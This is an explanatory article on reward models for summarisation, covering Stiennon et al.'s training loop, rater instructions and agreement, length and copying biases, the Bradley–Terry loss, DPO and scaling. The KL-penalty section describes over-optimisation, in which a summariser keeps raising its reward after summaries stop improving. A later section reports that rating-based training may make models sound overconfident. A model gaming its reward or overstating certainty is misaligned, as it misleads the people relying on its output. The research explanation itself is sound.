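# Reward models for summarisation: how a summary is scored and what a single score leaves out

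## What a reward model for summaries is

A reward model for summarisation is a machine-learning model that takes a source text, a request about it and a candidate summary, and returns one number, the reward, which estimates how good people would find the summary. Developers train it on human raters' judgements, then use it in place of the raters. They can use its scores to pick the best of several summaries or to train the summariser, the model that writes them. Researchers at OpenAI developed the technique in its present form in 2019 and 2020, working on Reddit posts and news articles, and by 2022 the company had applied the same method to general instructions.

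*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) includes a Reddit post by a woman planning her wedding. Her mother left when she was fourteen. On Friday she is going to look at dresses with her future mother-in-law, and she is afraid she will cry and offend her. She is also having trouble getting her bridal party together, because her best friend lives in another state and her sister, whom she isn't close to, expects to be maid of honour. In one summary of the post, she doubts whether she should try on dresses at all and whether the bridal party will get things done. The other covers only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law. Of the seven raters who compared the summaries, four chose the first and three chose the second.

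They split because each summary is better in a different way. The second has faithfulness, meaning that it contains only what the source supports. The first is less faithful because it says the woman has doubts about trying on dresses, which she never says. But the first has better coverage, meaning that it includes more of the source's important information, while the second leaves out the bridal party. Conciseness (leaving out what is unimportant or what nobody asked for) and coherence (being easy to understand on its own) differ little between the two. The researchers picked this case from ten disputed ones because it shows the trade-off so clearly, so it is harder than most. A reward model still has to give each summary one number, and the summary with the higher number ranks as better.

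### Why imitation falls short

The obvious way to build a summariser is to collect sources with human-written summaries, called reference summaries, and train a language model to reproduce them. This needs no reward. The model is given the source and the reference up to some point, and it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). The training loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token the human wrote. Suppose the reference reads "cycling to the beach". Two models that give "cycling" the same probability incur the same loss for that word, even if one gives most of the remaining probability to "biking", a harmless synonym, and the other to "driving", an invented fact. Stiennon and colleagues list this first among three problems with imitation. The second is that the loss pushes the model towards every reference, including the careless ones. The third is that the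 model always continues human text in training but continues its own text in use, where errors can accumulate.

Careless references are a problem in CNN/Daily Mail, one of the two datasets that the early research used. It pairs news articles with the bullet-point highlights that the news sites published beside them. The version in Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, has 287,113 training articles, with an average of 632 tokens per article (after truncation at 800) and 53 per summary. Stiennon and colleagues had raters score these references against a crude alternative, the first three sentences of the article. In 20 of 143 cases, the three sentences scored at least three points higher on a seven-point scale, and the researchers read those 20 to find out why. Thirteen of the references omitted a key point, often because the highlights were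 written for readers who had seen the headline. Ten contained information that was not in the article, so a model that imitated such references perfectly would make things up.

The other dataset, TL;DR (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read"), consists of about 3 million Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters. Stiennon and colleagues filtered it down to 123,169 posts whose reference summaries are 24 to 48 tokens long. About two thirds of these posts concern relationships, so they cover a narrow range of what people want summarised. They still trained on TL;DR because copying the opening sentences works well on news but badly on Reddit posts, which leaves a summariser more room to improve on that simple method.

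### From word overlap to human judgement

A summariser can also be optimised for a score. For years the usual score was ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in *ROUGE* (2004). It counts what a machine's summary shares with a human-written one, such as single words, word pairs and longer sequences. It needs a human-written reference summary for every source text, and it does not distinguish paraphrase from invention among the words that do not match.

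Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model writes a complete summary, receives a score for it, and shifts its probabilities towards summaries that score well. Papers in this field call the model being trained the policy, which here is the summariser. Training on ROUGE alone raised the single-word ROUGE score on CNN/Daily Mail from 38.30 to 41.16 but made the summaries harder to read. Human evaluators rated their readability 4.18 out of 10, against 6.76 for the same model trained only by imitation. One summary of a motor-racing report ended in stray fragments such as "In" and "And" but still scored 50.00, against 41.58 for the imitation-only model's version. Training on both objectives together raised readability to 7.04, slightly above the imitation-only model.

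ROUGE ranks summarisation systems fairly well when its scores are averaged over many sources, but part of the trouble is that it barely separates good from mediocre summaries of the same source. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) showed this with human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. The rank correlation between ROUGE and the ratings was between 0.26 and 0.29, depending on the version of ROUGE. Böhm, Gao and colleagues then fitted a model to the ratings. It used only the article and the summary, with no reference summary, and its correlation with the ratings was 0.505. They also trained the same summarisation system once with ROUGE as the reward and once with the learned reward. In a test on only 20 articles, three raters scored the learned-reward version higher on 75% of articles and the ROUGE version higher on 15%.

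At OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, did something similar with a larger language model and 60,000 human judgements, each a choice of the best among four summaries. They called the resulting summarisers "smart copiers". The models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% of the time on CNN/Daily Mail, skipping greetings and other preamble. Raters preferred the output to the reference summary for 96% of Reddit posts, which worried the researchers. They had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, which a hurried rater can check for quickly. Judgements also came in continuously while the summariser trained, which made poor rating hard to catch in time. The researchers concluded that judgements should arrive in batches, with the reward model held fixed in between.

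### The training loop

Stiennon and colleagues, many of whom were on the previous team, designed their procedure around that lesson. It starts with a summariser already trained to imitate the TL;DR references.

The researchers first collect several summaries of the same post, some from the current summariser, some from earlier versions, and sometimes the reference summary. They send these in pairs to raters, who choose the better one by following written instructions on what makes a summary good. Each choice is called a comparison. Because raters differ, the researchers also track agreement, the share of comparisons on which two judges pick the same summary, which would be 50% if both chose at random.

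Next, the researchers build the reward model by taking a copy of the imitation-trained summariser and adding a final layer that outputs a single number, the score. They train the whole model so that the summary the rater chose in each pair tends to get the higher score. This assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers one summary to another depends only on the difference between their scores. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and the researchers set it so that the reference summaries have an average score of 0.

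Then comes reinforcement learning, with an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation). The summariser writes token by token but receives its reward only once the summary is complete. What it maximises is the reward minus a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here x is the source, y the summary and r the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the summariser being trained would write y, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the model it started as. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty and was 0.05 in the main runs. If training has made a particular summary a hundred times more likely, the logarithm is about 4.6 and the summary loses 0.23 points of reward. The average of the logarithm over everything the summariser writes is the KL divergence, which measures how far the summariser has moved from its starting point. The deduction is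 therefore called the KL penalty. For the final 1.3-billion-parameter summariser the divergence was 18, which at this β means an average deduction of 0.9.

The penalty keeps the summariser from settling on one narrow way of writing, and keeps its output close to the kind of text in the reward model's training data, which people have judged. The score becomes unreliable on text far from that data, and the summariser can then keep raising its reward after people stop finding the summaries any better, a failure called over-optimisation.

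The last step is to repeat the process with new summaries from the improved summariser, new comparisons, and a new reward model fitted to everything collected so far. The first reward model was trained on about 10,800 comparisons, and the dataset that the team eventually released has 64,832. The researchers acknowledge that the real sequence was less orderly, since they chose which models to sample from as they went along. Raters spent thousands of hours on the training data, and the reinforcement learning for the largest summariser took about 320 GPU-days.

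A reward model is also useful without this further training. In best-of-N, the summariser writes N summaries of the same source, and the reward model scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. Stiennon and colleagues took N as high as 2,048. The method is wasteful because it takes N attempts to produce each summary a reader sees, but it leaves the summariser unchanged and so tests the score cleanly. If people like the chosen summaries less as N grows, the score is at fault. The distance from the starting model has an exact formula, log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 3.2 for N = 64 and only 5.2 for N = 512. At equal average reward, raters found best-of-N summaries about as good as those from reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning had moved much further from the starting model by this measure.

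### The 2020 result and its descendants

When raters compared model summaries with the reference summaries, they preferred those from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback 61% of the time, and those from a model ten times its size that had learned only by imitation 43% of the time. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback did even better, and it wrote good summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles without further training on news.

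The feedback models wrote longer summaries, and a statistical correction for length lowers their preference rate by about five points, to about 65% for the larger model. A limitation that is harder to correct for is that the researchers could not afford to have raters spend as many hours writing excellent summaries for a model to imitate as they spent on comparisons. So the experiment shows that comparisons plus reinforcement learning beat imitation of whatever Reddit users happened to write, but not that they beat imitation of carefully written summaries.

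OpenAI then extended the method from summaries to instructions of every kind. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors and fitted a reward model to their rankings of answers to some 33,000 prompts, most of them of the kind that customers had typed into OpenAI's own test page. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. On tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should add nothing to the source, InstructGPT's rate of invented information was 21%, against 41% for GPT-3. But summarisation made up only 4.2% of the prompts. In 2020 the request had been the same for every post, so the reward model did not need it as an input. From 2022 it did, because the same model scored summaries, stories and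 lists of ideas. Gehrmann (2025), who traces this history from ROUGE onwards in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that the InstructGPT paper does not evaluate the reward model itself.

Developers still use these scores for general assistants. They now often supplement the learned reward with a judge, a general language model that they prompt to rate or compare outputs. They may also give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria to apply one by one. Gehrmann notes that Google used rubric scoring alongside learned reward models for Gemini 2.5.

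Much of the newer work on summaries concerns text that another program will read. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a summariser that condenses an AI agent's history into a memory. Its reward is a judge's rating of how well hidden parts of the history can be reconstructed from the summary, minus a penalty for length. *MaxIM* (2026), which covers running summaries of dialogues and scientific papers, combines rewards for sufficient information, consistency between updates and success at a later task. In content moderation, *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) rewards a summary only when the decision that follows from it is correct. Its reward formula includes a separate faithfulness term, but the experiments set that term's weight to zero because the correct-decision reward and a KL penalty had proved enough to keep the summaries faithful.

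## What raters are asked to judge, and what they prefer

Stiennon and colleagues used their own judgement as the standard for their 2020 summariser. They wanted the best possible summaries in fewer than 48 tokens, and they judged a summary by how faithfully it conveyed the post to someone who read only the summary. Because they did not have time to compare tens of thousands of pairs of summaries themselves, they hired raters through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. They kept only the raters who agreed with them often enough, so a rater's choice was partly a guess at what the researchers would have chosen.

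### How a rater made a comparison

The researchers and a few early recruits first compared many summaries and discussed the cases on which they disagreed. The researchers then wrote instructions for a larger group. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of posts, and for some posts they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who met a minimum standard of speed and agreement stayed on. They earned an hourly wage rather than a fee per comparison, so they had little reason to rush.

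In the real task, the rater read the summaries before seeing the post and wrote down what each one seemed to say. The researchers called these notes "naive interpretations". Someone who already knows the story fills the gaps in a summary without noticing, so writing the notes first helps the rater spot ambiguities they would otherwise miss. The rater then read the post and compared the summaries on a 9-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was.

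The researchers continued to supervise raters throughout the project. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare raters and show them where they had differed. Raters could discuss difficult comparisons in a chat room or on a video call. The researchers dismissed those who performed worst.

### Six qualities and four scales

For comparisons, the researchers gave raters a list of six qualities, in this order:

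1. Essence: the summary represents the post well.
2. Clarity: it is easy to read and expresses its ideas clearly.
3. Accuracy: it has the same information as the post.
4. Purpose: it does what the post was meant to do, such as asking for advice.
5. Conciseness: it is short and to the point.
6. Style: it sounds like the post.

Qualities nearer the top of the list generally count for more. There is no other rule for trading one quality against another, such as essence against accuracy, and the researchers told raters that they would learn this through practice and feedback. The definition of accuracy is also loose, since a summary can fail to have "the same information" by adding something or by leaving something out.

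The researchers wrote separate, stricter instructions for evaluating finished summarisers. Under these instructions, raters scored summaries from 1 to 7 on four scales, three of which included descriptions of particular faults.

| Scale | Score of 1 | Score of 4 | Score of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Makes no sense | Errors or unclear wording slow the reader down | Entirely clear |
| Accuracy | Wholly false or invented | Makes at least one substantial claim that the post lacks or contradicts | Nothing false or misleading |
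| Coverage | Nothing relevant | Lacks at least one important point | Has every important point |
| Overall quality | Terrible | Acceptable, with much room to improve | Excellent |

A summary that makes any unsupported statement, however small, can score no higher than 5 for accuracy. The cap does not apply to overall quality, so a rater could give a summary 5 for accuracy and still call it excellent overall. Raters do not score conciseness separately. For news articles, the researchers told raters to care less about whether the summary matched the article's intent. They also told raters to care less about flowing sentences, because the reference summaries began as bullet points.

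Under these rules, the wedding-dress summary with the invented doubts about trying on dresses can score at most 5 for accuracy, or 4 if the rater considers the invention substantial. The other summary, about crying, deserves full marks for accuracy, but if the missing bridal party is important, it can score at most 4 for coverage. The faults are roughly the same size but on different scales, so a rater comparing the summaries has to decide which fault is worse.

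The order of the six qualities favours the unfaithful summary, because essence comes first and accuracy third. The researchers thought the summary about crying missed the general essence of the post. The unfaithful summary won by only 4 votes to 3. Most pairs in the training data had only one rater, so the reward model would normally have learned from one of those seven votes.

### How far people agree

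The main test of agreement used pairs of summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter summariser trained by imitation. Raters chose the same summary as a researcher 77% (±2 points) of the time, and two researchers chose the same one 73% (±4 points) of the time, so raters agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other. Both figures exclude comparisons on which someone was indifferent, which makes agreement look somewhat higher than it was. When the researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%.

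Some of the disagreement is noise, and a simple model gives a rough estimate of how much. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and that each person finds it independently with probability p. Two people then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Raters agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons in the training data, which implies that p is about 0.83. The majority of three such raters would be right about 92% of the time and would agree with a researcher on about 78% of comparisons. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority of three raters on the part of the data with enough ratings, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%, close to the prediction.

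The same agreement rate would result if there were no right answers and 83% of people preferred one summary while 17% preferred the other, so we can't use it to distinguish carelessness from taste. The 95% agreement after discussion is better evidence, because people who change their minds on hearing a reason had probably overlooked something. But these were colleagues who had written the standard together, and some may just have given way.

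Agreement also falls as the summaries improve. Two raters agreed 69% of the time on pairs from the small imitation-trained summariser and 60% of the time on pairs from the 6.7-billion-parameter summariser trained on feedback, although the second figure has a margin of error of six points. A likely reason is that poor summaries differ in their mistakes, while good ones differ mostly in emphasis.

Ziegler and colleagues found in 2019 that even honest raters, including themselves, struggled to be consistent when each candidate summary had a different defect. They suggested asking raters to describe a problem with the summary or correct it instead. Two people who disagree about which problem matters most may still agree that both problems are real.

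### Coverage, length and copying

When Stiennon and colleagues compared their summarisers on 7-point scales, average coverage closely tracked average overall quality, both on Reddit posts and on news. Coherence could explain little of the difference in overall quality, since every summariser scored well on it. Because these are averages for each summariser, they do not show how one rater weighs coverage against accuracy when comparing two summaries.

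A longer summary can cover more of the source, so it is hard to tell whether raters prefer the coverage or the length itself. For news articles, raters gave the first three sentences of the article an average of 6.23 for overall quality and the reference summary 5.54. The three sentences were also about 50% longer, at 475 characters against 314. The researchers estimated that they would have scored 5.68 at the references' length, so length accounts for about 0.55 of the 0.69-point gap.

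Faulty references also explain part of the gap. Without the 20 articles on which the three sentences won by three points or more, the references' relative score would rise by about half a point. That estimate is too favourable to the references, because it removes their worst results but keeps the 7 articles on which they won by a similar margin. The two explanations also overlap, because references that omit the main point are often short because they omit it. Even so, the raters had good reasons for their choice. The researchers read their explanations and generally agreed with them.

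Length matters much less on Reddit posts, where the summaries vary less in length. Always picking the longer of two summaries by the same summariser would have matched a rater's choice only 54% to 57% of the time.

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues gave raters about 100 example comparisons and a few lines of instructions. They told the raters that a good summary is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own, and that a bad one includes information that is not in the text. The raters preferred the first three sentences of the text to the reference summary for 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. They also slightly preferred those sentences to the output of the trained "smart copiers".

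Copying helps accuracy, because a sentence lifted whole from the source usually stays true. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model and found that 26 were accurate from the model that copied, but only 8 from the model trained by imitation. This difference would have given careful raters a reason to prefer copied text, but it does not explain why raters so strongly preferred it to summaries written by people. The researchers concluded that the raters were judging a different kind of quality from the one intended.

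The agreement rates give some support to this. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, where chance agreement is 25%, two researchers agreed 61% of the time and two raters 46%. For a researcher and a rater, the paper gives 38% in one place and 46% in another. If the 38% figure is right, raters agreed with each other more often than with the researchers who wrote their instructions.

In 2020, raters who were given longer instructions and constant feedback gave low scores to summaries that simply copied from Reddit posts. Better reference summaries may explain part of the change, because Stiennon and colleagues had filtered out many of the poor ones. Still, the two results suggest that how raters are trained can change, and perhaps reverse, what they prefer.

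### Errors that raters miss

A rater who follows instructions can still fail to notice an error. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* with crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. One group marked 900 texts for ten kinds of error. A different group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Only some of the texts were summaries of news articles; the others were product descriptions and how-to guides.

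The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts the overall rating from the errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors and misrepresenting the material in the request lowered it much less. For a summary, misrepresenting the material means being unfaithful to the source. Harmful content and poor fluency had no measurable effect, but they were too rare for the regression to show much about them.

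A second experiment suggests that errors have this low weight because people do not see them, rather than because they do not mind them. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make the models write cautiously or assertively, and checked some of the texts for errors themselves. The table gives the share of texts, excluding refusals, in which crowd workers and researchers each found an error.

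| Tone | Factual errors, crowd workers | Factual errors, researchers | Unfaithful to the request, crowd workers | Unfaithful to the request, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No added instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 texts for each tone, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% could easily be chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much harder to explain that way. The researchers knew what they were testing for, and they call their annotations a useful estimate rather than an unbiased one.

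Assertive texts also received higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality. It is unclear which causes the other, since good answers may simply sound confident. But if raters reward confidence for its own sake, training on their ratings could teach a model to sound more certain than it should. Hosking and colleagues found a hint of this in Llama 2, which was trained by reinforcement learning on human feedback. It was more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality, but the models differed in too many other ways to establish the cause.

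It is unclear how far these results apply to the raters of 2020. Some of the factual errors were claims that the crowd workers could check only by looking them up. The workers received 60 pence for each pair they checked for errors, so they earned more per hour if they skipped the search. The 2020 raters had training and hourly pay, and checking a summary against a Reddit post of at most 512 tokens is much easier than looking up claims. Hosking and colleagues expect that trained and properly motivated raters would reduce the problem.

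Scoring each quality separately does not fully solve the problem either. To test workers' attention, the researchers sometimes showed them a text that a model had written for a different request. The workers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as factually wrong more often, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. Their bad general impression had affected a specific judgement. Specific judgements also affected the general one. Overall ratings were more closely related to a text's errors when workers had just checked for those errors than when they gave only an overall rating. Listing qualities at the top of the instructions therefore probably also leads raters to give those qualities more weight in their overall judgement.

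### Preferences that raters bring with them

Raters also have preferences that do not depend on the source article. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers rate 12 systems' summaries of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles. In one condition, the workers saw the article and rated how well each summary covered its important information. In another, they rated how much they liked the summary without seeing the article.

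The systems' average scores with and without the article had a correlation of 0.926. Both sets of scores also correlated with summary length, at 0.875 and 0.833. Reading the article therefore made very little difference to which systems ranked highest. This doesn't prove that workers ignored the article, because there were only 12 systems and the longer summaries may have covered more.

In a small follow-up, Liu and colleagues tried to predict the scores that four workers, who had each rated about 20 examples, gave when they could see the article. A worker's own scores without the article predicted these better (a correlation of 0.404) than other workers' scores with the article did (0.188). Agreement rates alone don't show whether raters disagree through carelessness or taste. Careless errors would not carry over between conditions, so at least some of the disagreement between these workers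 came from lasting differences in taste, although four people are a very small sample.

The finding also raises a doubt about having raters read the summary first, as they did in 2020. Writing a naive interpretation exposes ambiguity, but it also gives raters time to form an opinion of the summary before they see the post. It would be easy to test, by varying the order, whether they keep that opinion after reading the post.

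Liu and colleagues tried to remove taste from the judgement. They split each reference summary into single facts, and workers only had to decide whether each fact appeared in the candidate. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.76, compared with 0.22 for ratings made with the article in view. The ranking of systems also changed. In the free ratings, a version of GPT-3 had the highest average, at 3.76 out of 5, and the reference summaries had the lowest, at 2.94. But GPT-3's summaries contained only 27% of the reference facts, while those of BRIO, a smaller model trained on the dataset, contained 43%.

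The drawback of reaching agreement this way is that workers no longer judge what is important, because the reference determines it. This is a serious problem on CNN/Daily Mail, where many references omit a key point. High agreement shows that people are applying a standard consistently, even if that standard is poor.

### Readers with a purpose of their own

The raters in all of these experiments did not need the summaries for anything beyond the rating task. Several studies from 2026 looked instead at summaries of scientific research. In two of them, each person judging a summary either specialised in the subject or had asked the question it was meant to answer.

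Readers clearly prefer readable text. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from various scientific disciplines compared summaries with versions that a language model had simplified. They found the simplified version better for understanding in 73 of 92 judgements. But the model sometimes simplified the text by replacing terms such as "latent variables" or "NP-hard" with generic paraphrases. This made the text less precise, which a reader from another discipline would find hard to notice.

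Readers do not always prefer simpler text. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% of participants preferred research abstracts that a person had written and a language model had edited, while 27% to 28% preferred each of the fully human and fully generated versions. One participant praised the balance between clarity and technical depth. Most of the preference for edited abstracts came from one experimental condition, in which 55% chose them, so it may depend partly on what readers know about a text.

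Cachola, Kriz and colleagues argue in *Information Satisfaction* (2026) that seeking agreement is a mistake when readers want different things. A researcher and a family doctor reading about the same vaccine need different summaries, so they ought to disagree about which is better. The study recruited 20 volunteers, including researchers, nurses and students, who submitted questions from their own work. Two language models summarised ten relevant abstracts for each question, once with a description of the reader's role and expertise and once without.

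With the stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, readers modestly preferred summaries fitted to their background, choosing them an estimated 65% of the time (95% confidence interval from just over 50% to 77%). Which model wrote the summary mattered more, with DeepSeek beating the weaker model, Llama 3.3, in 73% of their direct first-round contests. Because only the person who asked a question judged its summaries, the experiment could not measure whether readers with different backgrounds disagree. It supports the weaker claim that a reader's background affects what serves that reader.

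Experts can also want things that a list of qualities leaves out. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), ten specialists each wrote a 200- to 300-word summary of the research on a clinical question. They then judged summaries on other questions without knowing who had written them, and took off a point for each flaw in correctness, completeness or conciseness. Each question had one summary by a colleague and three by AI systems from early 2025.

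The specialists' own summaries scored close to those of the best model, Anthropic's Sonnet. The human summaries averaged 9.14 for correctness against Sonnet's 9.12, and 8.86 for completeness against 8.40, while both averaged 9.52 for conciseness. Yet the specialists chose the human summary as the best of the four in 26 of 50 judgements, about twice as often as chance. Some of this preference may be loyalty, because they correctly identified the human summary in 32 of 50 judgements. But recognising a colleague's work did not always determine their choice. One specialist thought a GPT-4o summary was perhaps more useful than the human one because it gave dosing ranges.

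The specialists' comments suggest other reasons. They valued exact doses, the landmark trials, an order that follows how a clinician thinks about treatment, and an attempt to interpret the evidence instead of listing it. Some of what they valued conflicts with the 2020 instructions' definition of faithfulness. They welcomed expert judgement given without a reference, and they did not want a summary to repeat an error in the source. Under the 2020 accuracy scale, a summary that corrected its source could score no more than 5.

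## How comparisons are turned into a score

A rater's choice between two summaries applies only to that pair. To score summaries that no rater has seen, a reward model has to learn from tens of thousands of choices what the preferred summaries have in common. Stiennon and colleagues built their reward model from a language model that could already summarise posts, so the raters' choices did not also have to train it to process text.

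### A language model with one output

A language model turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer using the tokens that came before. When the model generates text, a final layer converts the list for the latest token into a probability for every possible next token. A reward model replaces this layer with a linear one that multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight and adds up the results to produce the score. The list has 2,048 numbers in the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 4,096 in the 6.7-billion-parameter model.

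The input is the name of the Reddit forum, the post's title, the post, the label "TL;DR:" and the summary, followed by a special end token. The model's score is the output at that end token, where the list of numbers can reflect the post and the whole summary. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the 2020 system with openly available models and printed the output at every token of one summary. It was −4.87 at the first token, 0.24 at the closing question mark and 0.65 at the end token, and only the last of these is a score. Training never compares the earlier outputs with anything, so they do not show how good the summary was up to that point. A summary that breaks off without an end token has no valid score, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the 2020 code gave such summaries −1.

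The weights of the linear layer start at random values, and training goes through the comparisons once, 64 at a time. Both the starting weights and the order of the data affected the resulting reward model, so Stiennon and colleagues repeated the training with between three and ten random seeds and kept the model that did best on comparisons they had set aside.

### From a choice to a loss

The Bradley–Terry model links scores to choices. Suppose every summary has a positive strength, and the probability that a rater prefers summary A to summary B is A's share of their combined strength. If we write each strength as e raised to the power of the score r, then for a source x:

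P(A preferred to B) = e^r(x, A) / (e^r(x, A) + e^r(x, B)) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d) is the logistic function, which turns any difference d into a probability. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(x, A) gives the second form.

Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, the probability of all of them together is the product of the separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. For one comparison, this gives:

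loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

Training minimises the average of this loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. The table shows the loss for several values of the preferred summary's score minus the rejected one's.

| Score difference | Predicted chance of the rater's choice | Loss | Fall in loss per unit of added difference |
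|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The last column shows the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly a comparison changes the model. A pair the model ranks wrongly by 2 points has about seven times the effect of a pair it ranks correctly by 2 points.

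When several raters vote on the same pair, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability that a summary is preferred equals its share of the votes. Four of seven raters preferred the unfaithful summary of the wedding-dress post, so the score difference that minimises the loss for that pair is log(4/3), about 0.29. But most pairs had only one vote, and for those the loss keeps falling as the difference in favour of the chosen summary grows, however close the decision was. The difference stays limited because the same weights have to fit thousands of similar pairs, and some of those votes went the other way.

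The loss also ignores how sure the rater was, since it uses only the choice and not the rater's answer on the 9-point scale. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the less confident comparisons, the reward model became less accurate, so even hesitant choices contained useful information. Leaving out the raters who agreed least with others did not help either.

Because each summary gets a single score, the model also makes predictions about pairs that nobody compared. If summary A scores 1 point more than B and B scores 1 point more than C, then A scores 2 points more than C, and the model predicts that 88% of raters would prefer A to C. It cannot represent a circle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

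### An arbitrary zero for every source

Suppose we add some amount C(x) to the score of every summary of a source x, with a different amount for each source. The difference between two summaries of the same source stays the same:

[r(x, A) + C(x)] − [r(x, B) + C(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two summaries of the same post, so adding the same amount, C(x), to the score of every summary of post x doesn't change the loss. The comparisons therefore cannot determine C(x), and a summary that scores 1.2 on one post is not necessarily better than a summary that scores 0.3 on another. This doesn't affect which summary best-of-N selects, because all the candidates summarise the same source. In reinforcement learning, adding C(x) to the reward of every possible summary of a post also leaves the best way to summarise that post unchanged.

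Huang and colleagues scored all the reference summaries, took the mean and built a correction into the linear layer so that the references have an average score of 0. The same shift applies to the whole dataset, so it sets the general level of the scores but still leaves the separate C(x) for each post undetermined.

Huang and colleagues give an example in which the post's author lives with a girlfriend and has fallen for a friend. Their largest reward model scored the reference summary −1.66, an imitation-trained model's summary −3.42, and a reinforcement-learning model's summary 2.87. The differences imply that a rater would prefer the imitation model's summary to the reference 15% of the time and the reinforcement-learning model's summary to the reference 99% of the time. But the −1.66 does not show that this reference is worse than the average reference, because the post's offset C(x)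 could account for it.

Stiennon and colleagues compared scores across different posts when they checked their filtering of the dataset. The reference summaries they had removed for their length scored more than 0.5 lower on average than those they kept, which they took to mean that people were about 1.6 times less likely to prefer the removed ones. The 1.6 is a ratio of odds (e^0.5 is about 1.65) and corresponds to the 62% in the table. The loss does not guarantee that scores are comparable between posts, so the scores alone do not establish this conclusion. It is still plausible, because the C(x) may average out over thousands of posts.

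Even for a single post, the 99% should not be taken literally. Huang and colleagues found that agreement with raters was more frequent when score differences were larger, but the agreement rates did not match the probabilities the formula predicts. They suspect this is partly because the test comparisons were so varied.

Because C(x) is undetermined, it is also possible to do without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) computes the score from the summariser's own probabilities as β · log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], the same quantity that serves as the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. In theory, this score differs from the reward by an amount that depends only on the source, and that amount cancels out of the loss. Huang and colleagues trained DPO models and ordinary reward models on the same comparisons in the same order. The DPO scores agreed with raters less often at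 all three model sizes. One possible reason is that a reward model can change its score a lot through the linear layer alone, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens.

### More comparisons or a larger model

To find out what makes a reward model more accurate, Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the comparisons raised agreement with raters by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At these rates, going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons adds about 3.3 points, while going from the smallest model to the largest adds about 11. Getting the same gain as from doubling the model's size would require roughly three times as many comparisons, and each comparison takes a trained rater's time.

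Later work on the same data found similar gains from size. Huang and colleagues trained reward models on a file of about 92,900 comparisons, more than the 64,832 that the 2020 paper describes. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), a reanalysis of the release, notes that the file includes a batch the 2020 paper does not list as training data. Their models agreed with raters 62.8% of the time at 1 billion parameters, 66.9% at 2.8 billion and 68.9% at 6.9 billion. On news articles, which these models had not seen in training either, the figures were almost identical, at 62.7%, 66.5% and 68.6%.

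These averages hide large differences between batches of comparisons. The smallest model agreed with raters 77.1% of the time on one batch and 50.8% on another, which is no better than chance. The test data pair the sources of summaries in 241 ways, compared with 47 in the training data, which means much of the test consists of kinds of comparison the model has not seen.

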